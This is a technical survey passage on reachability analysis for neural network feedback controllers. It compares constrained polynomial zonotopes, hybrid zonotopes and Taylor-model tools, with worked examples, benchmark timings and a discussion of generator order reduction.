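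A verifier could in principle use a failed safety check in a later cycle to refine the starting set. In CORA's closed-loop algorithm, the factors of the starting states can persist from cycle to cycle, so an overlap with the unsafe region in cycle 30, for example, could give constraints on the starting states that might cause it. The verifier could then repeat the analysis for only those states. But each failed check would need its own refinement. The verifier would also have to enclose the products of factors in polynomial zonotopes before it could obtain linear constraints.

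Refinement can be used directly if a proof needs only one step. The cersyve benchmark in VNN-COMP combines the controller, a model of the plant and a learned safety certificate in a single network. The certificate defines a region of safe states, and the verifier has to show that the system cannot leave it. If this holds for every state in the region, the verifier doesn't have to carry a set from one cycle to the next, and it can soundly discard inputs already proved safe. In 2026 the benchmark had 12 instances with two to six state variables. CORA solved 11 of them, proving five safe and finding counterexamples for the other six.

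CORA's published methods and results use polynomial zonotopes to follow a closed loop over many cycles. Sasaki and colleagues describe its 2026 competition entry this way, and neither their description nor CORA's page on closed-loop verification mentions constrained zonotopes. Users can select constrained zonotopes for the network, but no published CORA method or benchmark result appears to use them to verify a closed loop.

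## Constrained polynomial zonotopes and hybrid zonotopes

Polynomial zonotopes can represent curved sets but generally not their exact intersections, whereas constrained zonotopes can represent intersections exactly but are always convex. In *Constrained Polynomial Zonotopes*, Kochdumper and Althoff (2020) argue for a representation that is closed under every operation a verifier needs, so that each operation gives a set of the same kind, and they propose constraining the factors with polynomial equations. A verifier could then keep a single nonconvex set instead of enclosing it in a convex one or splitting it into pieces. Hybrid zonotopes serve the same purpose using factors that can take only two values.

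### Polynomial equations on the factors

A constrained polynomial zonotope has the form

CPZ = { c + Σᵢ mᵢ(α) gᵢ : Σⱼ rⱼ(α) aⱼ = b, every αₖ between −1 and 1 }.

The mᵢ and rⱼ are monomials in the same factors, and the vectors aⱼ and b have one entry per equation. The representation has no separate independent generators, because an independent factor can become one more αₖ.

One equation is enough to describe the L-shaped image of the two neurons max(0, x) and max(0, −x) exactly:

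(1/2, 1/2) + (1/2, 0)α₁ + (0, 1/2)α₂, with α₁ + α₂ + α₁α₂ = −1.

The equation is equivalent to (1 + α₁)(1 + α₂) = 0, so α₁ or α₂ must be −1, which makes the corresponding output zero. The unsafe point (1/2, 1/2) would need α₁ = α₂ = 0, which violates the equation.

To intersect two sets, one keeps the centre and generators of the first, keeps the constraints of both, and adds equations stating that a point of the first equals a point of the second. For example, take a piece of a parabola and a rectangle:

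S₁ = { (1, 0)α₁ + (0, 1)α₁² },

S₂ = { (0, 5/8) + (1, 0)α₂ + (0, 3/8)α₃ }.

The rectangle covers heights from 1/4 to 1. Equating the two coordinates gives

α₁ − α₂ = 0,  α₁² − (3/8)α₃ = 5/8.

Since α₃ lies between −1 and 1, the second equation restricts α₁² to [1/4, 1], so α₁ lies in [−1, −1/2] or [1/2, 1]. The intersection consists of two separate arcs, but a single constrained polynomial zonotope with two generators and two equations still describes it. A polynomial zonotope could not represent it, because polynomial zonotopes are always connected.

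The formula for the union of two sets also uses two extra factors, with the constraint α₁α₂ = 1, which holds only if both are 1 or both are −1. Their shared value selects one of the two sets, and a second equation sets the factors of the other set to zero. That equation has 2 + 2p₁ + 2p₂ + 2p₁p₂ terms for sets with p₁ and p₂ factors, or 242 terms for two sets with ten factors each.

Kochdumper and Althoff compared ten set representations on seven operations, and only constrained polynomial zonotopes had an explicit formula for all seven. The table shows how computation grows with the dimension n, assuming that the numbers of factors, generators and constraints grow in proportion to n and that maps have n outputs.

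| Operation | Computation |
|---|---|
| Cartesian product | constant |
| Minkowski sum | n |
| Convex hull | n² |
| Intersection | n² log n |
| Linear map | n³ |
| Union | n³ log n |
| Quadratic map | n⁴ |

These figures are for one operation. Repeated quadratic maps still make the set grow quickly, as they do for polynomial zonotopes.

Constrained polynomial zonotopes include intervals, zonotopes, constrained zonotopes, bounded polytopes, polynomial zonotopes, Taylor models and ellipsoids. For instance, a disc is the set of points (1, 0)α₁ + (0, 1)α₂ with α₁² + α₂² − α₃/2 = 1/2, because α₃ lets the sum of squares range from 0 to 1. Kochdumper and Althoff exclude general star sets because their definition allows arbitrary logical conditions on the coefficients. The bounded star sets used by neural network verifiers are constrained polynomial zonotopes.

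The paper's one experiment maps a triangle through a function that has different formulas on the two sides of a parabola. The method intersects the triangle with each region, encloses the two images and forms their union, which took 0.63 seconds in CORA. The experiment includes no neural network or feedback loop.

### Easy to construct, hard to query

To prove safety, the verifier must also show that the intersection with the unsafe region is empty. A linear program can check this for constrained zonotopes, but polynomial equations make the problem nonconvex. The equation α² = 1 allows only α = 1 and α = −1, so the constraints can express any number of yes-or-no choices. Testing for emptiness is therefore NP-hard, and every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

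An easier test replaces each product with its own factor, which makes the equations linear. For the L, replacing α₁α₂ with a new factor β gives α₁ + α₂ = −1 − β. The sum of the two outputs can then be anything from 0 to 1, so the set becomes the triangle that constrained zonotopes and star sets gave, which contains (1/2, 1/2). Linear programming can check the relaxed set quickly, but in this example the relaxation removes the nonconvexity that the proof needed.

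Proofs about goal regions require deciding whether one set lies inside another, which is also hard. *Inclusion conditions for the Constrained Polynomial Zonotopic case* (Gheorghe, Alanwar and Stoican, 2026) proposes a test that looks for matrices expressing the first set's centre, generators and constraints in terms of the second's. The test uses logarithms to turn products of factors into sums, and adds inequalities meant to keep the second set's factors between −1 and 1.

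Gheorghe and colleagues tested six possible inclusions among three sets in the plane. Their method gave the right answer each time, in 0.6 to 1.3 seconds. CORA took 9 to 11 seconds and confirmed none of the three true inclusions, which they attribute to preprocessing steps that enlarge the sets.

However, the conditions as printed do not guarantee inclusion. The interval [−1, 1] can be written as α and [0, 1] as α². Both have centre 0 and generator 1, so the equations hold and the logarithmic inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0. The test then accepts [−1, 1] as a subset of [0, 1]. It also accepts the square of all points (α₁, α₂) as a subset of the curve (α, α³). The proof bounds only the absolute values of the factors, so it ignores their sign in the first case. In the second, it does not check that a single value of α produces both coordinates. CORA's failures were conservative, but a false inclusion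 could lead to a false safety proof.

### One binary factor per ReLU neuron

A hybrid zonotope is a constrained zonotope in which some factors are binary:

HZ = { c + Gξ + Hζ : Aξ + Bζ = b, −1 ≤ ξᵢ ≤ 1, ζⱼ = −1 or 1 }.

Fixing the binary factors of a hybrid zonotope leaves a constrained zonotope, so a hybrid zonotope with k binary factors is a union of up to 2ᵏ convex polytopes. Every hybrid zonotope is also a constrained polynomial zonotope, because the constraint ζ² = 1 expresses the binary condition. But a hybrid zonotope has flat faces, and all its other constraints are linear.

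Chung and Kousik (2025), in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, give an explicit encoding of a ReLU neuron. For an input x between −1 and 1 and output y, it is

x = (1 − ξ₁ − ξ₂ − ζ)/2,  y = (1 − ξ₂)/2,

ξ₁ + ξ₃ + ζ = 1,  ξ₂ + ξ₄ − ζ = 1.

If ζ = 1, the second constraint requires ξ₂ + ξ₄ = 2, which is possible only if both are 1. Then y = 0 and x = −(1 + ξ₁)/2, which covers the inputs from −1 to 0. If ζ = −1, the first constraint requires ξ₁ = 1. Then x and y are both (1 − ξ₂)/2, which covers the inputs from 0 to 1. The binary factor thus selects one of the two branches of ReLU, and the graph is exact. Since max(0, −x) = max(0, x) − x, the same binary factor is enough to describe the L.

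Connecting the neuron to the previous layer takes one more equation. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) therefore gives 4n continuous generators, n binary generators and 3n constraints for a network with n neurons, in addition to those of the input set. For the cruise controller, that is at most 400 continuous generators, 100 binary generators and 300 constraints per control cycle, whereas a list of its convex pieces could in principle have about 10³⁰ entries.

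In *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, Zhang and Xu (2022) compute exact reachable sets for the whole feedback loop when the plant is linear. They also give a safety test that succeeds if and only if the system avoids the unsafe region. The test is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables are restricted to whole numbers or, as here, to two values.

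A hybrid zonotope avoids storing an exponential number of pieces, but a solver answering a query about it may still have to consider every combination of binary factors. Chung and Kousik note that testing a hybrid zonotope for emptiness is NP-complete. In practice, solvers fix a few binary factors at a time and use linear programs to rule out large groups of combinations. They still split the set, but only as far as each query requires.

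### How long the queries take

Chung and Kousik used this safety test to train networks. They adjusted the network's weights to reduce how far the input set can shrink before its image no longer touches the unsafe region. A mixed-integer program has no useful derivatives, so training uses a linear relaxation. Every five training steps, an exact mixed-integer check determines whether the network is safe.

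They tested networks with two inputs and two outputs on a desktop computer.

| Neurons per hidden layer | One exact check | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.004 s | 0.08 s |
| 60 | 0.026 s | 2.8 s |
| 240 | 0.32 s | 47.9 s |
| 120, 120 | 0.42 s | 47.4 s |
| 80, 80, 80 | 1.40 s | 48.7 s |

All the networks became safe. For the single layer of 240 neurons, computing derivatives took 98% of the training time, so the mixed-integer programs were not the bottleneck. These programs became harder with depth, and a check took more than four times as long with 240 neurons in three layers as with 240 in one. An earlier training method based on constrained zonotopes needed 1,598 seconds for 20 neurons and timed out with 30.

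The study also tests a feedback loop in which a controller with three neurons sets the acceleration of a point mass. After 12.6 seconds of training, an exact check proved that every state in a nonconvex safe region stays in the region after one time step. As in the cersyve benchmark, this one-step proof covers all later steps. In a third test, the method took 13.7 seconds to find a plan for parking a drifting car. The guarantee for this plan is weaker, because Chung and Kousik estimated the error of their learned car model from samples.

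Without such an invariant region, the binary factors accumulate over time. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies controllers that remember earlier inputs. The plant is two carts connected by springs and dampers, with four state variables. A recurrent network with four memory units replaces the plant's equations, and another with eight units acts as the controller. Only neurons whose input can have either sign need binary factors. There were three such neurons at the second time step and nine at the fifth, where the analysis ended.

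Zhang and Xu limit the growth by letting the user cap the number of binary factors. Their method ranks the undecided neurons by the area of their triangle relaxation. It describes those with the largest triangles exactly and relaxes the rest by letting each neuron's ζ take any value between −1 and 1. The reachable sets were exact with a cap of nine and visibly larger with a cap of two.

The example is too small to show an advantage over splitting, since nine binary factors give at most 512 pieces. Zhang and Xu also report no running times. The results are exact only for the network that stands in for the plant, and the analysis does not bound how far that network deviates from the real carts.

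### Nonlinear plants and smooth activation functions

Hybrid zonotopes have flat faces, so they can enclose a curve but not represent it exactly. In *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition*, Siefert, Bird and colleagues (2023) break the plant's equations into functions of one or two variables. They replace each curve with a chain of short straight pieces, widen the chain by a bound on its error, and use binary factors to select a piece. The decomposition avoids a grid over the whole state space, whose size would grow exponentially with the number of variables.

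In one example, a ReLU network with two layers of ten neurons controls a pendulum that can start at any angle. Computing the next reachable set took 5 milliseconds. Every third step, the method replaced the set with a simpler enclosure, which took 49 seconds each time. Finding the range of each state variable over all 15 steps took 34 seconds, and plotting the sets took about two hours.

Siefert and colleagues also compared their method with the 2022 and 2023 versions of other tools on a competition benchmark, a pendulum whose controller has two layers of 25 ReLU neurons. For a small starting set, their method took 312 seconds, while CORA took 0.5 seconds. For a larger one, with angles from 0 to 1, their method took 2,377 seconds but was the only one to finish with a usable enclosure. It spent more than 96% of its time on the periodic convex enclosures.

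The other tools ran without splitting and with settings chosen for the small set. Siefert and colleagues looked for better settings but found none. NNV could handle the larger set after they divided it into 160 parts. The comparison shows that a richer set representation can replace splitting but takes a lot of computing time. The method encloses the states only at the ends of its time steps, which were 0.05 seconds apart, whereas CORA also covers the motion in between.

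*Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) presents a backward method that handles smooth activation functions and nonlinear plants together. It encloses all states from which the system could enter the unsafe region within a given number of discrete steps. If none of these enclosures overlaps the starting set, the system is safe at those steps. The method covers sigmoid and tanh neurons and the plant's nonlinear functions with chains of polytopes, and each polytope adds a binary factor. With four polytopes per neuron, a tanh controller with 100 neurons would need 400 binary factors for each step, four times as many as a ReLU controller of the same size.

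## Taylor models: polynomials with an interval remainder

Hybrid zonotopes cover a plant's curved motion with flat pieces, each of which adds a binary factor, whereas Taylor models approximate the motion with a polynomial. Taylor models were an established tool for nonlinear differential equations before anyone used them to verify neural controllers. They give the state at each moment as a function of the starting state. A closed-loop proof needs this kind of dependence, and recent tools track it through both the controller and the plant.

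### Definition and arithmetic

A Taylor model of a function f over a box D consists of a polynomial p and an interval I, the remainder, such that

f(x) ∈ p(x) + I for every x in D.

The order of the model is the highest degree p may have. Any polynomial can serve as p if I contains its error, so p need not be a Taylor expansion, despite the name.

*POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of enclosure. A range enclosure is one set that contains all the states reachable at a given time. A functional enclosure, such as a Taylor model, gives a separate small set for each starting state. A verifier can therefore enclose the states reachable from part of the starting set by substituting that part into the finished polynomial, without repeating the analysis.

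Adding two Taylor models means adding their polynomials and their remainders. Multiplication is harder because it raises the degree. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *POLAR*, give the product of two models of order k as

(p₁, I₁) · (p₂, I₂) = (p₁p₂ − r, I₁·B(p₂) + B(p₁)·I₂ + I₁·I₂ + B(r)).

Here r contains the terms of p₁p₂ of degree above k, and B(p) is an interval that contains all values of p over the box.

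With order 2 and a variable α between −1 and 1, multiplying the polynomials of the Taylor models 1 + 0.2α + 0.1α² ± 0.01 and 0.5α gives 0.5α + 0.1α² + 0.05α³. The cubic term exceeds the order, so it goes into the remainder as ±0.05, and the old remainder adds ±0.01 · 0.5 = ±0.005. The product is 0.5α + 0.1α² ± 0.055. Most of this remainder comes from the cubic term, which α determines exactly but the verifier now treats as an unknown error. A polynomial zonotope has no maximum degree, so it would keep the cubic term as a generator until order reduction removed it.

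### Solving the plant's equation

For a plant ẋ = f(x), a standard method called Picard iteration starts from the constant x₀ and repeatedly computes

xⱼ₊₁(t) = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ f(xⱼ(s)) ds.

For ẋ = −x², the first round gives x₀ − x₀²t and the second gives x₀ − x₀²t + x₀³t² − x₀⁴t³/3. The exact solution is x₀/(1 + x₀t), whose expansion begins x₀ − x₀²t + x₀³t², so each round matches one more power of t. To bound the remaining error, the verifier chooses a trial remainder and checks it, much as CORA's plant analysis does. If another round of the iteration gives a remainder inside the trial one, the model contains every solution.

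The result is a polynomial in the starting state and time t. Setting t to the end of the control cycle gives the starting set for the next cycle, and substituting the cycle's whole time interval covers the motion between readings.

### A polynomial zonotope with an upright error box

Once its box is scaled to [−1, 1]ⁿ, a Taylor model is a polynomial zonotope. The terms of the polynomial are the dependent generators. The remainder supplies one independent generator for each state variable, parallel to that variable's axis. For instance, the model with components α₁ + 0.5α₁α₂ ± 0.1 and α₂ ± 0.2 is the set

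(1, 0)α₁ + (0, 1)α₂ + (0.5, 0)α₁α₂ + (0.1, 0)β₁ + (0, 0.2)β₂.

A polynomial zonotope can have any number of independent generators, pointing in any direction. To convert one into a Taylor model, a verifier must either enclose these generators in an axis-aligned box or introduce new variables for them.

Wang and colleagues don't count polynomial zonotopes as functional enclosures, because their factors are not the variables of the starting state. The representation allows them to be, though, and whether they are depends on how a tool handles the factors. CORA's closed-loop algorithm can keep the factors of the starting state from cycle to cycle, and as long as it does, its set is also a function of the starting state. Order reduction can break this relation.

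### How the remainder grows

The remainder must stay an axis-aligned box, so it grows under rotation, whereas a zonotope would rotate the error exactly. If the state is (α₁, α₂) with a remainder of ±0.01 in each component, eight turns by 45 degrees return the polynomial part exactly to (α₁, α₂) but enlarge the remainder to ±0.16. After sixteen turns, the remainder is ±2.56, which is larger than the polynomial part.

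Feedback makes the remainder grow even without rotation. In the one-variable plant x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) with the controller u = −x/2, an error that raises x by 0.1 also lowers u by 0.05, so half the error disappears within one cycle. A zonotope captures this because x and u share the error's factor. Plain Taylor arithmetic adds the two remainders as if they were unrelated and gets 0.15 instead of 0.05. If the verifier encloses the controller's two ReLU neurons with linear bands, the Taylor model's half-width after five cycles is 3.3, compared with 0.24 when the errors keep their factors and 16.4 when the verifier drops the link between x and u altogether. The Taylor model keeps that link for the starting state but loses it for the errors.

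Curved activation functions enlarge the remainder further. Squaring p + I gives p² + 2pI + I², and Taylor arithmetic replaces p in the middle term with its interval bounds. In *Verisig 2.0*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues identify these bounds as a major source of remainder growth inside a network, because the bounds form a box around a set that may be long, thin and tilted.

### Preconditioning and shrink wrapping

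Verisig 2.0 applies two remedies from the analysis of differential equations to networks with sigmoid or tanh neurons. One, preconditioning, turns the coordinates so that the box fits better. At each layer, the tool collects the linear coefficients of the Taylor models in a matrix M and factors it as M = QR, where Q is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) and R is upper triangular. It encloses the neurons in the coordinates given by Q and then combines the result with the remaining terms.

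A rectangle with half-lengths 1 and 0.1, tilted by 45 degrees, has an upright bounding box with an area of 2.42. In the rotated coordinates, the bounding box is the rectangle itself, with an area of 0.4. Only the linear terms determine the rotation. Ivanov and colleagues argue that, after scaling, the linear terms usually cause most of the excess, because the higher-order terms are products of numbers no larger than 1.

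Shrink wrapping replaces a Taylor model that has a large remainder with one that has no remainder but covers a slightly larger set. Verisig 2.0 uses the bounding box of the current set and gives each side a new variable, so that later steps can track the old errors exactly. It does this when the remainder is larger than one millionth and also larger than 1% of the set's total range.

In the one-variable loop, shrink wrapping in every cycle reduces the half-width from 3.3 to 0.24, the same as for a zonotope. With more variables, it can enlarge the set. If the state is (α, α) with a remainder of ±0.02 in each component, the set is a thin diagonal strip with an area of 0.16. Shrink wrapping replaces the strip with its bounding box, which has an area of 4.16 and includes states in which the two components have opposite signs. The new variables also describe the current state instead of the starting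 state, so the model is no longer functional in the original sense. Ivanov and colleagues nevertheless found in initial experiments that the box was as precise as the classical form of shrink wrapping, which keeps some of the higher-order terms.

Verisig 2.0 proved the required property for 16 of 17 combinations of plant and network, and the first Verisig proved it for 11. Both versions used Taylor models, but the first also translated the network into a system of differential equations, so the remedies may not explain the whole difference.

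### Symbolic remainders

POLAR deals with the rotation problem by waiting until after the last layer to compute an interval. The linear part of each layer multiplies the error box I by a matrix. POLAR stores the box and the matrix separately and multiplies the matrices of successive layers together. In the rotation example, the eight matrices multiply to the identity, so the error remains ±0.01.

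A box multiplied by a matrix is a zonotope, so POLAR gives the Taylor model the tilted independent generators that a polynomial zonotope already has, but only while the model passes through the network. This covers only linear effects, and errors that pass through higher-order terms still go into a box. The number of matrix products also grows with the square of the number of layers.

Huang and colleagues measured the benefit on a quadrotor with twelve state variables and a controller with three layers of 64 sigmoid neurons. The table gives the width of the remainder for one state variable after 50 control cycles. "Bernstein" means POLAR could also use Bernstein polynomials, an alternative to Taylor expansions, for the neurons.

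| Radius of starting set | Order | Plain Taylor | Symbolic remainders | Bernstein | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.00075 | 0.00013 | 0.00068 | 0.00012 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 0.00049 | 0.000062 | 0.00047 | 0.000062 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.0090 | 0.0019 | 0.0078 | 0.0016 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.0050 | 0.00092 | 0.0047 | 0.00081 |
| 0.4 | 4 | failed | failed | failed | 0.037 |

Symbolic remainders made the error five to eight times smaller and usually shortened the running time. For the smallest starting set, order 2 with symbolic remainders was more precise than order 4 without them, so the treatment of old errors mattered more than the degree of the polynomial.

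After the last layer, however, POLAR turns the stored errors into an interval. The plant step then treats an error in the state as unrelated to the controller's response to it, which also caused the problem in the one-variable loop. CORA's joint set of states and inputs preserves the linear part of this response.

### Bernstein polynomials for ReLU

Taylor expansions need derivatives, and ReLU has none at zero, so Verisig 2.0 cannot analyse ReLU networks. A Bernstein polynomial needs only the function's values at evenly spaced points. For an activation function σ on [l, u], with t = (x − l)/(u − l), it is

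p(x) = Σₛ σ(l + s(u − l)/k) · C(k, s) · tˢ(1 − t)ᵏ⁻ˢ,  s = 0, …, k.

For a convex function such as ReLU, p never falls below the function. Huang and colleagues prove that the gap for ReLU is widest at x = 0, where it equals p(0), so the verifier can find the exact error range by evaluating p once.

On [−1, 1], the Bernstein polynomial of order 2 is (x + 1)²/4, the same as CORA's closed form, and the gap is 0.25. The two differ when the positive side of the interval is longer. On [−1, 9], the closed form's error range is 1.87 wide, while the Bernstein polynomial's is 0.81, slightly narrower than the linear band's 0.9.

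For smooth activation functions, POLAR computes both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial and keeps the one that leaves the smaller remainder after the whole layer. This isn't always the more accurate polynomial, because a steeper one passes on more of the error already in its input. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with two cubic approximations of the sigmoid. The remainders they report differ by almost a factor of two, but their formulas give a difference of only about 2%.

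### JuliaReach: zonotopes for the network

Other tools use Taylor models for the plant and a faster method for the network. In JuliaReach, that method is the zonotope analysis of Singh and colleagues. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021) designed the conversion between Taylor models and zonotopes in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*.

To get a zonotope from a Taylor model, JuliaReach keeps the linear terms as generators and encloses everything else in a box. Their example has the components

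1.7 − 0.5α₁ + 0.4α₂ + 0.6α₁²,

1.2 + 0.3α₁ + 0.8α₂ + 0.6α₂².

Each squared term ranges over [0, 0.6], which is 0.3 ± 0.3. The zonotope therefore has centre (2, 1.5) and generators (−0.5, 0.3), (0.4, 0.8), (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3). The conversion loses the fact that α₁ and α₂ determine the squared terms.

Converting from a zonotope back to a Taylor model could lose much more precision. If the verifier put the network's output in a box and rebuilt the state from the zonotope, the losses would add up in every cycle. To avoid this, Schilling and colleagues use order reduction to give the output two generators per input, half of them parallel to the axes. Such a set converts exactly into a linear Taylor model, with the parallel generators as its remainder. JuliaReach also keeps the state's Taylor model from the end of the previous cycle, with all its nonlinear terms, and replaces only the inputs.

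This preserves the relations among the state variables, but the algorithm writes each input in its own new variable, so the joint model doesn't record which input belongs to which state. With a single input, the input's model is an interval, and the one-variable loop would widen to 16.4, as it does when the verifier drops the link between input and state.

The benchmark plants were easier to analyse. JuliaReach was the first tool to analyse every problem in the 2021 competition. It had to split the starting set for two of the six problems that Schilling and colleagues present: the unicycle-model car (into 24 parts) and TORA. They attribute this to coarse zonotope enclosures of those two controllers. The missing dependency between state and input may also have contributed.

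### CROWN-Reach: linear bounds for the network

CROWN bounds the output of a whole network between two linear functions of its inputs. It works backwards from the output, so the bounds on each neuron account for the later layers. CROWN-Reach, as Sasaki and colleagues describe it, combines these functions symbolically with Taylor models of the plant. It also splits the starting set and analyses the parts in parallel, computing the network bounds on GPUs and the Taylor models on CPUs. A paper detailing the algorithm is still in preparation.

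*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) explains why Taylor models and CROWN fit together. A linear Taylor model c + Az + I is the region between two parallel linear functions of z. If CROWN's lower and upper bounds are restricted to the same slope, they also form a linear Taylor model. CROWN normally requires a box of inputs, so the method substitutes c + Az for the network's input and applies CROWN over z, which ranges over a box.

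The inputs then share variables with the state, so the method keeps the linear part of the link between them. It loses the curvature because it encloses quadratic terms in an interval before applying CROWN. The alternative, passing Taylor models through the network directly, is often too loose at order 1 and too slow at higher orders.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) argue in *Closing the Loop* that POLAR and CORA cannot easily benefit from specialised network verifiers because they use one representation for the whole loop, while CROWN-Reach can use such a verifier but has to reason across two representations. Their own algorithm, CLIPPER, drops Taylor models and encloses the plant's nonlinear functions between linear bounds too. It joins all the time steps into one large graph, which preserves the links between them, then propagates bounds through the graph and splits neurons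 or state ranges where the bounds are too loose. However, CLIPPER models the plant in discrete steps, so its proofs do not cover the motion between steps.

### Spacecraft guidance and estimated remainders

In *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*, Evans and Armellin (2026) apply Taylor polynomials to spacecraft guidance with a smooth controller, a neural network with sine activation functions. They insert the network directly into the equations of motion, so it acts continuously instead of once per control cycle, and expand the whole closed loop as a polynomial of order 4 in the starting state.

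The method evaluates each trajectory at an event, such as the closest approach to a target, instead of at a fixed time. It inserts a polynomial for the event time into the polynomial for the motion, which gives the state at the event as a function of the starting state. Where the estimated error is too large, the method halves the starting set along the variable that contributes most to the error. For an expansion of order 4, halving a one-variable domain divides the error bound by 32.

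In the first test, a spacecraft had to arrive near a target within set limits of position and speed. The method divided the starting region into 35 parts and rated 30 of them safe, covering 92.2% of the region. The second test was a transfer from Earth to Mars that takes about 1,114 days. The method needed 478 parts for this test, and moving the start by an arbitrarily small amount in some directions led into a part rated unsafe. Evans and Armellin conclude that this controller is arguably inadequate.

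These ratings are not proofs. The method fits an exponential curve to the size of the coefficients of each order and extrapolates it to order 5 to estimate the remainder. For

1 + 0.1x + 0.01x² + 0.001x³ + 0.0001x⁴ + x⁶

on [−1, 1], the extrapolation gives an error of 0.00001, but the true error reaches 1. The numerical integration of the trajectories adds an error that the method does not bound either. To prove that the 30 parts are safe, a verifier would need a guaranteed remainder, and that remainder would grow over the flight in the ways that preconditioning and symbolic remainders are meant to control.

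## What is lost when generators are reduced

A polynomial zonotope, unlike a Taylor model, has no maximum degree, so the verifier has to limit the set's size by order reduction. Whether polynomial zonotopes are worth their computing time depends partly on this step, because reduction can remove the curvature and shared factors that make them tighter than plain zonotopes.

### How fast the generators multiply

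The formula of Kochdumper and colleagues for the image under a quadratic function keeps all existing generators in rescaled form. It also adds one generator for every square and one for every product of two generators. If a product involves an independent factor, the new generator is independent too. A set with h dependent and q independent generators therefore ends up with

h + h(h + 1)/2 dependent generators and

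q + hq + q(q + 1)/2 independent generators.

Suppose a network has two inputs and layers of 50 ReLU neurons, and every neuron's input can have either sign. If the verifier approximates every ReLU with a quadratic, each layer adds 50 independent generators for the approximation errors.

| | Dependent generators | After merging equal exponents | Independent generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 2 | 0 |
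| After layer 1 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| After layer 2 | 20 | 14 | 1,575 + 50 |
| After layer 3 | 119 | 44 | 1,345,500 + 50 |

Nearly all the added generators come from the errors. After the second layer, 14 generators are enough to describe how all 50 outputs depend on the two inputs, up to the fourth degree. The other 1,625 represent errors and products that contain errors. With linear bands in both layers, the set would have two dependent and 100 independent generators, which is why Kochdumper and colleagues suggest linear approximations as an alternative to reduction in deep networks.

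The example in CORA's manual allows 1,000 generators. A set stays within that limit after a quadratic layer only if it enters the layer with at most 43 generators. One quadratic layer of 50 neurons adds 50 error generators, so a second quadratic layer of this width always requires reduction.

The output layer can undo much of this growth without losing accuracy. If a controller has only one output, all the error generators that the network adds to the joint set of states and inputs point along the input axis. Raghuraman and Koeln (2020), in *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes*, note that parallel generators of a zonotope can be added together without changing the set. The 1,625 errors of the second layer would then combine into a single generator. Lossy reduction is hardest to avoid in the wide hidden layers, where generators are rarely parallel, and in the plant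 update, which adds new errors at every time step.

### Merging, dropping and boxing

When the same product of factors multiplies two dependent generators, the verifier can replace them with their sum without losing anything. In the second layer above, six monomials occur twice. For example, α₁²α₂² is both the product of α₁² and α₂² and the square of α₁α₂. Merging can also tighten the computed bounds, because generators that point in opposite directions cancel before the algorithm bounds them. Kochdumper and Althoff prove that merging is exact for constrained polynomial zonotopes too, in both the constraints and the generators.

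If the set is still too large, the reduction that Kochdumper and Althoff propose for sparse polynomial zonotopes takes three steps:

1. Sort all generators by length and select enough of the shortest ones.
2. Replace the monomial of each selected dependent generator with a new independent factor. This turns the selected generators into a zonotope.
3. Enclose this zonotope in a box, which needs only one generator per dimension.

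To reduce the second layer's 1,639 generators to 1,000, the algorithm has to replace about 690 of the shortest with 50 new ones. Generators with high exponents are usually short, so removing them also keeps the exponents from growing without limit. But length is a crude measure of importance, because it depends on the units of the state variables and doesn't account for how strongly the plant will amplify an error later.

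Steps 2 and 3 lose different things. Suppose that a state x and a control input u form the joint set

(x, u) = (1, −1/2)α + (0.2, −0.1)α³,

so that u is always −x/2, and that the next state is x + u. The table follows the second generator through the reduction.

| | Next state | Computed half-width | Possible x for α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 0.5α + 0.1α³ | 0.6 | 0.525 |
| After step 2 | 0.5α + 0.1β | 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
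| After step 3 | 0.5α + 0.2β₁ + 0.1β₂ | 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.7 |

Replacing α³ with β breaks the link to the starting state, which α describes. This doesn't widen the bounds on the next state, but it can widen later ones. If a later step adds −0.1α³, the two cubic terms cancel in the original set, and the computed bounds are ±0.5. With β in place of the first α³, they no longer cancel, and the bounds are ±0.7. Boxing widens the bounds immediately because it gives x and u separate factors, which discards the information that this part of the input opposes this part of the state.

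Boxing loses more precision in wide layers. The box is exactly as wide as the zonotope along each axis, but a neuron in the next layer receives a weighted sum of all the coordinates. If the generators and weights point in random directions, boxing increases the boxed generators' contribution to the range of this sum by an average factor of about √(2n/π) in n dimensions, or 5.6 for a layer of 50 neurons. Only the shortest generators are boxed, but there can be hundreds of them.

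Reduction can preserve the gain of a richer set because step 1 mostly selects products of errors. These generators are already independent, so step 2 removes no dependencies from them. The few dependent generators that represent the curvature are kept as long as they are longer than the errors.

### Turning independent generators into dependent ones

As boxes and approximation errors accumulate over many time steps, the independent part of the set grows relative to the dependent part, which makes each further quadratic map less precise.

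Kochdumper and Althoff show the effect for the plant ẋ = −x + x², with x between −1 and 1 and a time step of 1. If the starting set is x = α, the linear and quadratic parts of the solution are 0.368α + 0.632α², which ranges from −0.054 to 1. A plain zonotope needs a new factor for α², which widens the range to between −0.368 and 1. The same happens to a polynomial zonotope whose only generator is independent.

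CORA can reverse this through an operation called restructuring. It first reduces the independent generators to one per dimension, then makes their factors dependent by giving them identifiers. Relabeling the factors does not change the set, but the reduction usually enlarges it. The enlargement is smaller than with an axis-aligned box because Kochdumper and Althoff's method first rotates the axes to fit the spread of the generators. The 2026 CORA manual by Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues still lists restructuring.

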